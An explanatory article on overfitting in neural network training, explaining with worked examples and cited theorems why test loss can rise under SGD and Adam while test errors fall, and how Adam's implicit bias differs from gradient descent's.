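# Why Adam can reach low training loss while test loss rises, and what this says about overfitting and generalisation

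## How training loss, test loss and accuracy differ, and how SGD and Adam update a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on a set of training examples. An optimiser is the rule that sets each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, estimated on a small batch of examples. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

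People train networks to use on new examples, and they estimate how well a network will perform on these by testing it on a set held out of training. Under Adam, the training loss often approaches zero while the test loss falls early and then climbs. Meanwhile, the share of test examples that the network gets wrong may rise, stay level or fall. Whether the network has overfitted therefore depends on whether one measures test loss or test errors. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) found more test errors under Adam than under SGD, even when Adam's training loss was equal or lower.

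### Loss and accuracy

For each input, a classifier computes a raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class of example $i$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that only the true probabilities minimise this quantity in expectation. It therefore measures how good the model's probabilities are. Test error, a cruder measure, is the share of unseen examples for which a wrong class has the highest logit, and accuracy is one minus that share.

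In this example, a network classifies five test images, each of a cat or a dog, early and late in its training. The table shows the probability it assigns to the correct animal each time.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Correct | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3 of 5 | 0.67 |
| Late | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4 of 5 | 0.93 |

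The late network has more correct answers and a higher loss. Nearly all of that loss comes from the fifth image, which contributes −log 0.01, or about 4.6, before averaging. A network that gave a probability of 0.5 every time would have a lower loss, 0.69, although its answers would be worthless.

An example's margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when the network is wrong. With two classes, the loss on an example with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Doubling all the logits changes no predictions, but it lowers the loss on an example with margin 2 from 0.13 to 0.02 and raises the loss on an example with margin −2 from 2.1 to 4.0. If the network already classifies every training example correctly (training data that permit this are called separable), scaling up the logits brings the training loss closer to zero but raises the loss on any test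 example with a negative margin. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) explain that test loss can rise while test errors fall because the loss increases more on the points that are still wrong than it decreases on the newly corrected ones.

Measurements on image classifiers fit that account. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), a cross-entropy network's loss on misclassified test images rose markedly after epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Such images also tend to stay misclassified. *Mixing between the Cross Entropy and the Expectation Loss Terms* (2021) followed a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with 10,000 test images. At epoch 70, the network misclassified 2,623 test images while giving the correct class a probability below 0.2, and it classified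 only 88 of these, about 3%, correctly at epoch 90. Of the 611 misclassified images where that probability was above 0.2, it classified 38% correctly at epoch 90. Late training thus mostly corrects near misses, and the images on which the loss can increase most stay misclassified.

Overfitting usually means that a network's fit to the training data improves while its performance on unseen data gets worse. Training loss alone is therefore not enough to detect it, and *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) lists the belief that zero training loss proves overfitting among common student misconceptions. "Performance" can mean either the loss or the error, and researchers usually train classifiers on the loss but judge them by the error. The generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on test data, is ambiguous in the same way.

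### What "divergence" can mean

The word covers three different events, and advice about one of them can be useless for another.

In the mildest case, the test loss rises while the test error holds steady or improves. Guo and colleagues observed this while studying calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence in its predictions and its accuracy. Their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 improved in both loss and error when the learning rate dropped at epoch 250. The test loss then rose for the rest of training, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that a network can overfit to the loss without overfitting to the error.

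Language models show the same pattern. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) includes a model with a billion weights trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion distinct tokens of text. Models of this kind kept improving on benchmarks after their validation loss (the loss on another held-back set) began to rise. This happens because multiple-choice tests compare the losses of the answer options. If the loss on the right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the loss on the best wrong answer rises from 2.2 to 3.5, the model does better on the test even though it predicts the text less well. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model for 50 epochs on simulated household tasks. Validation loss reached its lowest point within the first few epochs, but the success rate could keep improving much later, including on harder unseen tasks. The improvement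 was uneven, with sharp drops at some checkpoints, so training for longer did not guarantee a better agent.

The divergence is more serious when the test error rises too. *Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018) gives an example on CIFAR-100, with deliberately wrong labels on some training images. The test error dropped when the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 128, then climbed as the network began to fit the wrong labels. The climb was steeper with more wrong labels, but the error still rose somewhat when there were none. The network had overfitted by both test loss and test error, and stopping earlier would have left it with fewer errors.

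In the third event, training itself fails and the training loss rises sharply. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) produced this in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, using the one-variable function $\theta^2/2$. Gradient descent converges on this function at any learning rate below 2. With Adam, the loss fell steadily and then jumped, even at learning rates far below 2. Adam divides its steps by a running average, which had shrunk along with the gradients. This made the steps too large, and the average responded too slowly when the gradients grew again. This failure is separate from the puzzle about test loss, which starts from a training loss close to zero.

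### The update rules

Let $w_t$ be a weight at step $t$, $g_t$ its gradient on the current batch and $\eta$ the learning rate. SGD takes the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

SGD with momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum $u_t$ in which older gradients gradually fade:

$$u_t = \gamma u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, u_t$$

With the common choice $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant gradient accumulates to ten times its size, while gradients that keep switching sign largely cancel.

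Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

The settings β1 and β2 control how quickly older gradients fade from each average. Kingma and Ba recommend β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, with a learning rate of 0.001 and an ε of 10⁻⁸. With these values, the averages cover roughly the last ten and the last thousand steps. AdaGrad and RMSProp, two older adaptive optimisers, also divide by the size of past gradients. AdaGrad adds up all the squared gradients since the start, while RMSProp uses a fading average, as Adam does, but without bias correction.

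Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Bias correction compensates by dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$. After one step with the default settings, $m_1$ is a tenth of the gradient and $v_1$ is a thousandth of its square. Without correction, the first step would be $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. The corrected averages are exactly $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so the size of the step is almost exactly the learning rate. The correction fades as $t$ grows.

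In this example, two weights have first gradients of 1 and 0.001, and SGD and Adam both use a learning rate of 0.001. The last row repeats Adam's first step with both gradients a billion times smaller.

| | Step for first weight | Step for second weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, gradients 1 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| Adam, gradients 1 and 0.001 | 0.00100000 | 0.00099999 | 1.00001 |
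| Adam, gradients 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² | 0.0000909 | 0.0000001 | 909 |

In the second row, Adam has kept little more than the signs of the gradients. Later steps also depend on how consistent the gradient is. If it alternates between +1 and −1, $m_t$ settles near ±0.05 while $v_t$ stays at 1, and the weight moves by about a twentieth of the learning rate each time. Kingma and Ba describe the ratio of the two averages as a signal-to-noise ratio, and they show that a step rarely exceeds the learning rate by much. The main exception is a weight whose gradient becomes nonzero after a long time at zero, as happens with a rare feature. That weight can move by about 3.2 times the learning rate.

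### What ε does

The constant ε was added to the formula to prevent division by zero. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) notes that it also makes Adam's updates depend partly on the scale of the gradients. In that paper's experiments, training was unstable when ε was too small, and results were worse when it was too large.

The default ε of 10⁻⁸ is, on average, small beside real gradients. *On the $O(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{K^{1/4}})$ Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by $\ell_1$ Norm* (2025) studies Adam and AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay directly to the weights. It reports that the variance of the gradient noise per weight was about 10⁻⁶ for a ResNet-50 image network on CIFAR-100, 10⁻⁹ for the same architecture on the larger ImageNet dataset and 10⁻¹⁰ for the language model GPT-2. The square roots of these variances, which are the values to compare with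 ε, lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, at least a thousand times the default. Because these are averages, many weights may still have far smaller gradients.

Once the gradients are small beside ε, the picture changes, as the last row of the table shows. The denominator is then nearly ε for every weight, and the update becomes

$$w_{t+1} \approx w_t - \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\hat m_t$$

All weights now share one scale factor, so Adam no longer adapts the step size to each weight. It still uses a fading average of gradients, which equals momentum's running sum times $1-\beta_1$ when $\gamma = \beta_1$. Once the bias correction has faded, Adam is therefore SGD with momentum at a learning rate of $\eta(1-\beta_1)/\varepsilon$. This rate is 10,000 at the default settings, but it multiplies gradients well below 10⁻⁸.

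A network can enter this regime in two ways. The first is through raising ε and increasing the learning rate in proportion. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, use this limit to show that Adam contains momentum as a special case. Across four of their tasks, the best values of ε for the adaptive optimisers spanned ten orders of magnitude. The second is through continued training, because on separable data the gradients shrink with the training loss and eventually fall below any fixed ε. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, analyse this shift from sign-like to gradient-like steps. Its practical importance is less clear. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, set ε to zero in their theorems on the grounds that it typically remains negligible throughout a real training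 run.

### Solutions that fit equally well

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit them in infinitely many ways, so the sizes of an optimizer's steps can affect test performance by changing which weights it reaches. For example, suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, whose features are 2 and 1 and whose target is 5. Under squared error, every pair of weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ has zero loss. Gradient descent from zero always moves $w_1$ twice as far as $w_2$ and ends at (2, 1). Adam with ε at zero moves both weights by the same amount, and with a learning rate that decays enough for it to settle, it ends at (5/3, 5/3). The training example gives no basis for choosing between these solutions, but for a new example with features 0 and 1, the first predicts 1 and the second about 1.67.

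Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is an optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though no penalty in the loss favours them. No finite weights bring cross-entropy loss to exactly zero, so on separable data the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit, and its predictions depend only on the direction in which the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues stress that this direction depends on the optimiser, and that most solutions with minimal training loss would do badly on new data.

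Such solutions can also differ in sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss curves upward around the final weights. It is usually measured as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Bai and colleagues note that plain gradient descent becomes unstable when this eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so a larger learning rate rules out sharper solutions.

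## A CIFAR-10 network trained with SGD: test loss doubles while test errors fall

Test loss can also rise under SGD, which gives a baseline for judging Adam. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate and no regularisation, and measured loss and error on a validation set during training.

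| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Training error | Validation error | Norm of the last layer's weights | Loss per wrong answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 4% | 12.4% | 13.6 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 16.5 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 20.3 | 8.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0% | 8.9% | 25.9 | 11.3 |
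| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 0% | 8.9% | 27.5 | 13.3 |

The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls by over a quarter. (The final error is 8.9% in the paper's table but 8.3% in the caption of its plot.) The norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) also doubles.

The last column is an estimate added to their figures. It assumes that correctly classified images have zero loss, which makes the average loss per misclassified image 0.52/0.124, or about 4.2, at epoch 50 and 1.18/0.089, or about 13.3, at epoch 4,000. These are upper estimates, because correctly classified images always have some loss. If that loss averaged 0.1 per image, the two values would be 3.5 and 12.2. Either way, the average loss per error roughly tripled. A loss of 4.2 means that the network gave the correct class a probability of 1.5%, and a loss of 13.3 means about two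 in a million.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came early. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the validation loss rose by half, but the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be noise in a single run. The table is therefore good evidence that test loss can double without errors rising, but weaker evidence that thousands of extra epochs make a network more accurate.

The pattern does not require momentum. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD at a fixed learning rate and saw the same pattern.

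### Why the weights keep growing

Soudry and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about linear classifiers. Suppose there are two classes, and $x_n$ holds the features of training example $n$. Reverse the signs of all the features in one class, so that a correct answer always means $w \cdot x_n > 0$. The product $w \cdot x_n$ is then the example's margin, and the training loss, summed over the examples, is

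$$L(w) = \sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot x_n}\right)$$

If the data are separable, some weight vector $w_*$ gives every example a positive margin. From any finite $w$, a small step in the direction of $w_*$ raises every margin and so lowers the loss. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights, and no finite weights minimise the loss. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent still drives the gradient towards zero. This can happen only if every margin, and with it the norm of the weights, grows without limit.

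The direction of growth depends on the hardest training examples. Once an example has a large margin, its contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-\text{margin}}$. An example with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as a similar one with a margin of 10. After the weights double, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. The examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, therefore come to determine almost the whole gradient, and the weights end up as a combination of them. Soudry and colleagues prove that this combination points in the largest-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Formally, it is the direction of the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

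$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n$$

The hard-margin support vector machine, an older classification method, solves the same problem explicitly. Gradient descent reaches the same direction even though the loss has no term for the distance to the boundary.

The speed of growth follows from the same exponential. Suppose the weights are already $g\hat w$ for some number $g$. The support vectors have margin $g$, so the gradient is proportional to $e^{-g}$, and $g$ grows more slowly the larger it gets. The function that grows at the rate $e^{-g}$ is $g = \log t$, whose slope is $1/t$. The full result is

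$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. It holds from any starting point and at any learning rate below a threshold set by the data and the loss function.

A support vector's margin is $\log t$ plus a bounded amount, so its loss is proportional to $e^{-\log t} = 1/t$. The other training examples have larger margins and their losses fall faster, so the total training loss also falls as $1/t$.

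If the largest-margin direction misclassifies a validation example, with $\hat w \cdot x = -c$, that example's margin is about $-c\log t$. Its loss is always greater than minus its margin, so the loss grows at least as fast as $c \log t$, up to a constant. Because no other example can have a negative loss to offset this growth, one misclassified validation example is enough to make the validation loss grow without limit.

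A single error may not make the growth in average loss visible. With 10,000 validation examples and $c = 1$, it adds only 0.00023 each time the training time increases tenfold. The size of the rise depends on how many errors remain and how far they lie on the wrong side of the boundary.

Soudry and colleagues exactly solve a case that illustrates the result. The only training example has features (1, 0), and gradient descent takes vanishingly small steps on the loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which is nearly the same as cross-entropy when margins are large. The first weight at time $t$ is then $\log(t + e^{w_1(0)})$, and the second never changes. We start the weights at (0, 1) and add two test examples with features (−1, 0) and (0.15, −1).

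| | $t = 100$ | $t = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (4.6, 1) | (9.2, 1) |
| Training loss | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Angle from the largest-margin direction | 12.2° | 6.2° |
| Margin of the first test example | −4.6 | −9.2 |
| Margin of the second test example | −0.31 | 0.38 |
| Test errors | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average test cross-entropy loss | 2.7 | 4.9 |

As the weights turn towards the largest-margin direction, the classifier starts to get the second test example right, while the growing norm keeps raising the loss on the first. The weights turn slowly, and the angle only halves when the training loss falls a hundredfold. In general, the distance from the largest-margin direction shrinks as $1/\log t$, while the training loss shrinks as $1/t$. Predictions can therefore still change and improve long after the training loss has become tiny.

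Soudry and colleagues extend the two-class result to cross-entropy with any number of classes, again for almost all separable datasets. Nacson and colleagues prove that SGD with a small fixed learning rate approaches the same direction as full-batch gradient descent, at the same logarithmic speed. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* that adding momentum to full-batch gradient descent or SGD leaves the direction unchanged. Adam's weights also grow on separable data, and can grow faster.

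### Which test examples cause the rise

If this explanation also holds for neural networks, the rise in test loss should come from a minority of test examples. Alternatively, many correct answers could become borderline, so the loss rises a little across the test set. *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks* (Venter, Theunissen and Davel, 2021) examines the loss of each example separately to find out which happens.

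The first experiments used 95 small fully connected networks, 57 trained with Adam and 38 with SGD. Each was trained on 5,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits until it classified all of them correctly. The hidden layer had between 7 and 2,000 units. In the narrow networks, validation loss rose and accuracy fell, as is usually expected with overfitting. Loss and accuracy both tended to rise in the wider networks.

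Another 80 networks varied in depth, width, batch size, optimiser and amount of training data, each with a learning rate chosen by validation error. Some were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, and their validation loss tended to rise much more, even while accuracy was still improving.

Venter and colleagues then examined four networks closely, two trained with Adam and two with SGD. All had three hidden layers of 100 units. In each, the validation loss reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy held steady or improved slightly. The loss kept falling on the vast majority of validation images, but the average rose because the losses on a small minority became extreme.

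These were also largely the same images throughout training. Venter and colleagues counted an image as an outlier when its loss exceeded the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. Images with extreme losses at the end had been outliers for most of training, while most images were never outliers and ended with small losses. The threshold falls with the typical loss, so an image with a moderate loss can count as an outlier late in training, but the extreme final losses do not depend on the threshold.

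Some weights grew markedly at the same points in training when the extreme losses occurred. Venter and colleagues suggest that the networks enlarged these weights to fit unusual training images. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by keeping the weights small.

The larger network in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, a 50-layer ResNet trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, shows the same split. Its loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the misclassified images accounted for the entire late increase in test loss. This also supports the estimate above that nearly all of the late validation loss comes from wrong answers.

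Test loss can therefore rise with SGD as well as with Adam, even when the network has not become worse at classification. The rise means that the network's probabilities have become worse on average, which matters to anyone who uses them. Rescaling the logits after training can partly correct these probabilities.

### When the errors rise as well

The theorem guarantees that the boundary moves away from the nearest training examples, but not that test errors fall. Soudry and colleagues expect fewer test errors only "for many datasets". If some training labels are wrong or random, a classifier that fits them all has to bend its boundary around those examples, and even the largest-margin solution may generalise poorly.

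Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyse such a case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. The features follow a Gaussian distribution, and each label is drawn at random with probabilities given by a logistic model, so even the true weights misclassify a constant share of examples. The trained model has at least as many effective weights as training examples and can fit every label. As gradient descent continues, its test loss goes to infinity. If training stops at the right time, both test loss and test error approach the best achievable values as the dataset grows.

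In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples, test loss and test error both grew once gradient descent began to fit all the labels. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a class of these problems, no classifier that fits every training label can do well without an enormous dataset. Their lower bound on such a classifier's excess error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Halving the bound requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

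This result does not contradict the CIFAR-10 run, whose labels are much cleaner. But it means we cannot dismiss a rising test loss as harmless without checking the errors. The proof does not provide a rule for when to stop, because its ideal stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice.

### How far the theorem reaches in deep networks

Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers deep networks only in special cases. It applies to the last layer if that layer's inputs eventually stop changing and are separable. It also applies if training changes only one layer, the loss goes to zero and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. Ordinary training changes all the layers at once, so the theorem doesn't cover the CIFAR-10 run, although the run behaves much as the theorem describes.

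The resemblance to the linear case is also loose in places. The norm of the last layer grew roughly logarithmically, but the training loss fell about 3,300-fold while the number of epochs increased 80-fold. That is much faster than the $1/t$ decay of the linear case, although Soudry and colleagues describe the network's decay as approximately $1/t$.

Later theorems go further. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, consider networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. A network of $L$ layers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, has this property if it has no bias terms. Once the training loss is low enough to ensure that every training example is correct, the norm of the weights grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$ and the loss falls as

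$$\frac{1}{t(\log t)^{2-2/L}}$$

The norm grows more slowly than in the linear case, but the output depends on the $L$-th power of the norm, so the logits again grow as $\log t$. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that the weights of such networks also settle on a direction, in the limit of very small steps. The loss on a test example that this direction misclassifies therefore grows logarithmically, as it does for a linear model.

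These theorems show that the direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but other directions may have a larger one. The theorems also don't cover networks with biases or with the skip connections found in most modern image networks. In Ji and Telgarsky's experiments on CIFAR-10, the margins of a DenseNet, which has both, still appeared to converge.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to many networks with skip connections, for two classes and an exponential loss. Its starting condition is stricter, because the training loss must already be below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from exact scaling.

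All of these theorems for deep networks apply only after the network classifies every training example correctly. In the CIFAR-10 run, the validation loss had already risen from 0.52 to 0.77 by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of its training images. So more than a third of the total rise came before the theorems could apply.

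## Adam on data it can fit perfectly: how fast confidence grows and which solution it reaches

On separable data, gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradients shrink, so the margins grow only as fast as $\log t$. Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so the steps can stay large even when the gradients are tiny. The margins can then grow much faster, and so can the loss on any test example that the network gets wrong.

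Gronich and Vardi work out the speed in *Watch Your Step*. Their theorem covers the homogeneous networks that Lyu and Li studied, whose output scales with the $L$-th power of the weights. If the learning rate is constant or decays slowly, the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ at step $t$ follows

$$-\log \mathcal{L}(t) \approx \frac{c_2}{2}\,t, \qquad c_2 \approx -\log \beta_2$$

Each step therefore multiplies the loss by about $\sqrt{\beta_2}$, so the loss decays exponentially, whereas gradient descent lowers it roughly as $1/t$. "Slowly" here means more slowly than $t^{1/L-1}$, which is $t^{-1/2}$ for two layers and $t^{-2/3}$ for three. A constant learning rate meets this condition in any network with at least two layers.

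### How β2 sets the pace

Adam's average of squared gradients, $v_t$, can fall to no less than $\beta_2$ times its previous value in one step, because the new squared gradient is never negative. Its square root, which Adam divides by, can therefore fall to no less than $\sqrt{\beta_2}$ times its previous value, or about 0.9995 times at the default setting.

If the loss fell faster than that, the gradient would shrink faster than the divisor, because once the network fits all its training data, the gradient is proportional to the loss, apart from a slowly changing factor. The steps would then become exponentially small, and the loss would stop falling.

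Now suppose the loss fell more slowly. The divisor would shrink along with the gradient, and each weight would keep moving by a roughly constant share of the learning rate. At a constant learning rate, the weights would grow in proportion to $t$ and the output of an $L$-layer network in proportion to $t^L$. Since the loss is exponentially small in the output, $-\log\mathcal{L}$ would grow at least as fast as $t^2$ in a network with two or more layers, which contradicts the assumed slow fall. The loss therefore settles at the only rate that avoids both contradictions, where each step multiplies it by $\sqrt{\beta_2}$.

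The long-run rate in this result does not depend on the learning rate, but lowering β2 from 0.999 to 0.99 makes the loss fall ten times as fast on a log scale. For linear classifiers the learning rate does matter, because their output cannot grow faster than the sum of the learning rates. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that, for these classifiers, a learning rate of $t^{-a}$ with $a$ below 1 makes $-\log\mathcal{L}$ grow at least in proportion to $t^{1-a}$. That is slower than in deeper networks but still much faster than $\log t$.

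Gronich and Vardi checked the rate by training three-layer ReLU networks without biases to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 MNIST images. They set ε to zero, started from very small weights and trained until the loss reached 10⁻²⁰. Over the last 10,000 steps, $-\log\mathcal{L}$ rose at close to the predicted rate when the learning rate was constant or decayed as $t^{-0.1}$, $t^{-0.3}$ or $t^{-0.5}$. It rose considerably more slowly when the learning rate decayed as $t^{-0.7}$, which is just past the threshold for three layers.

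### What the rate means for a misclassified test example

The table's numbers are inferred from the theorem, not measured, for a network with two or more layers, a constant learning rate and β2 = 0.999. The smallest training margin is roughly $-\log\mathcal{L}$, and the network misclassifies the test example with a margin of minus half the smallest training margin. For gradient descent, the table uses $\log t$ as the smallest training margin.

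| | Step 20,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest training margin, Adam | 10 | 50 |
| Smallest training margin, gradient descent | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Loss on the test example, Adam | 5 | 25 |
| Loss on the test example, gradient descent | 5 | 5.8 |

If 5% of the test set looks like this example, the average test loss rises between the two steps by 1.0 under Adam and by 0.04 under gradient descent. The number of test errors stays the same in both cases.

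The calculation relies on the theorem's assumptions. There are two classes, every gradient comes from the full training set, the steps are infinitesimally small, ε is zero and β1 is no larger than β2. The model must be homogeneous, which rules out biases. It must also fit the training data perfectly, with the loss going to zero and the margin not vanishing relative to the size of the weights. The table also assumes that the direction of the weights has settled, so that test and training margins grow in proportion.

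The individual entries are rough because, for networks with three or more layers, the theorem allows an error of order $\log t$, which is about 10 at step 20,000. (For two layers, it guarantees only that the error grows more slowly than $t$.) The increase of 40 between the two steps should be more reliable than either value alone, since $\log t$ rises by only 1.6.

The limit on how fast $v_t$ can shrink follows from the update rule alone, so it holds for any batch size, but Gronich and Vardi's proof that the loss falls at this rate needs full-batch gradients. Like the theorems for gradient descent, the result does not cover any rise in test loss before the network fits its training data.

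### When ε ends the fast growth

With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, growth at this rate cannot last. If $\sqrt{v_t}$ starts near 1 and shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{\beta_2}$ per step, it reaches 10⁻⁸ when $c_2t/2 = \log 10^8 \approx 18.4$, near step 37,000. The gradient of a single weight is usually smaller than 1 at the start. If $\sqrt{v_t}$ starts at 10⁻³, it reaches 10⁻⁸ near step 23,000. The smallest training margin would by then be about 18 in the first case and 12 in the second.

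After that, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, and the margins grow logarithmically again. For linear classifiers with decaying learning rates, Fan and Szepesvári prove that the training loss after the switch is proportional to $\varepsilon/(1+V)$, where $V$ is the sum of the learning rates since the switch. If the same formula holds at a constant learning rate of 0.001, then over the 63,000 steps from step 37,000 to step 100,000 the loss falls by a factor of only 64 and the margin grows by about 4. The test example in the table would then have a loss of about 11 at step 100,000 instead of 25.

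That is still about twice its loss under gradient descent. By the $\log t$ rule, gradient descent would need around 100 million steps to reach the margin of 18 that Adam has at step 37,000. So ε limits the growth in confidence, but only after Adam is far ahead of gradient descent.

### Two ways to measure a margin

Weight growth changes the loss, but test errors depend only on the direction of the weights. To compare directions, we divide the smallest training margin by the size of the weights (or by its $L$-th power in a homogeneous network). The ℓ2 margin measures size by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the ℓ∞ margin by the largest absolute weight. Gradient descent tends towards a large ℓ2 margin, as Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers.

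Maximising the two margins can produce different classifiers. Suppose the only training example belongs to the positive class and has features 2 and 1. If the sum of squared weights is fixed, the margin is largest when the weights point in the direction (2, 1). If only the size of the largest weight is limited, the margin is largest when both weights reach that limit, which gives the direction (1, 1). A new input with features −1 and 1.5 scores −0.5 with weights (2, 1) and 0.5 with weights (1, 1), so the two classifiers put it in different classes.

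Zhang and colleagues prove that on separable data, full-batch Adam with ε set to zero approaches the largest possible ℓ∞ margin. The proof requires the learning rate to decay to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. As the learning rate decays, the gradient changes less over the steps that Adam averages, so the running averages of the gradient and squared gradient approach the current values. Adam's step is then close to the learning rate times the sign of the gradient.

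The rest of the argument compares how fast the smallest training margin and the largest weight grow. Let $\gamma$ be the largest ℓ∞ margin that any classifier can achieve. A sign step of size $\eta$ raises $-\log\mathcal{L}$, and with it the smallest training margin, by at least about $\gamma\eta$. Over many steps, no weight grows by more than about $\eta$ per step. The smallest margin divided by the largest weight therefore approaches $\gamma$, which by definition it cannot exceed.

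Adam converges faster than gradient descent. With a learning rate of $t^{-1/2}$, the bound on Adam's remaining gap shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. Gradient descent's gap shrinks as $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50 examples and 50 random features. They generated ten datasets and used the one on which the two solutions differed most. After a million steps, Adam had approached the largest ℓ∞ margin, whether ε was zero or 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, had approached the largest ℓ2 margin.

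In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend the ℓ∞ result to deeper networks that are smooth and homogeneous, using learning rates that decay faster than $t^{1/L-1}$. They prove that if the direction of the weights converges and keeps a positive margin, the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the ℓ∞ margin. A related ℓ∞ result exists for AdamW.

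They tested this on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd, and on a four-layer convolutional network that classified 4,096 CIFAR-10 images as cats or airplanes. The learning rate decayed as $t^{-0.8}$, and ε was 10⁻²⁰, small enough to have no effect. In both tests, gradient descent with normalised steps reached the largest ℓ2 margin. Adam reached a larger ℓ∞ margin than gradient descent, and Signum, which steps by the sign of the averaged gradient, reached a larger one than Adam. This fits the theory that Adam reaches a large ℓ∞ margin because it approximates sign steps.

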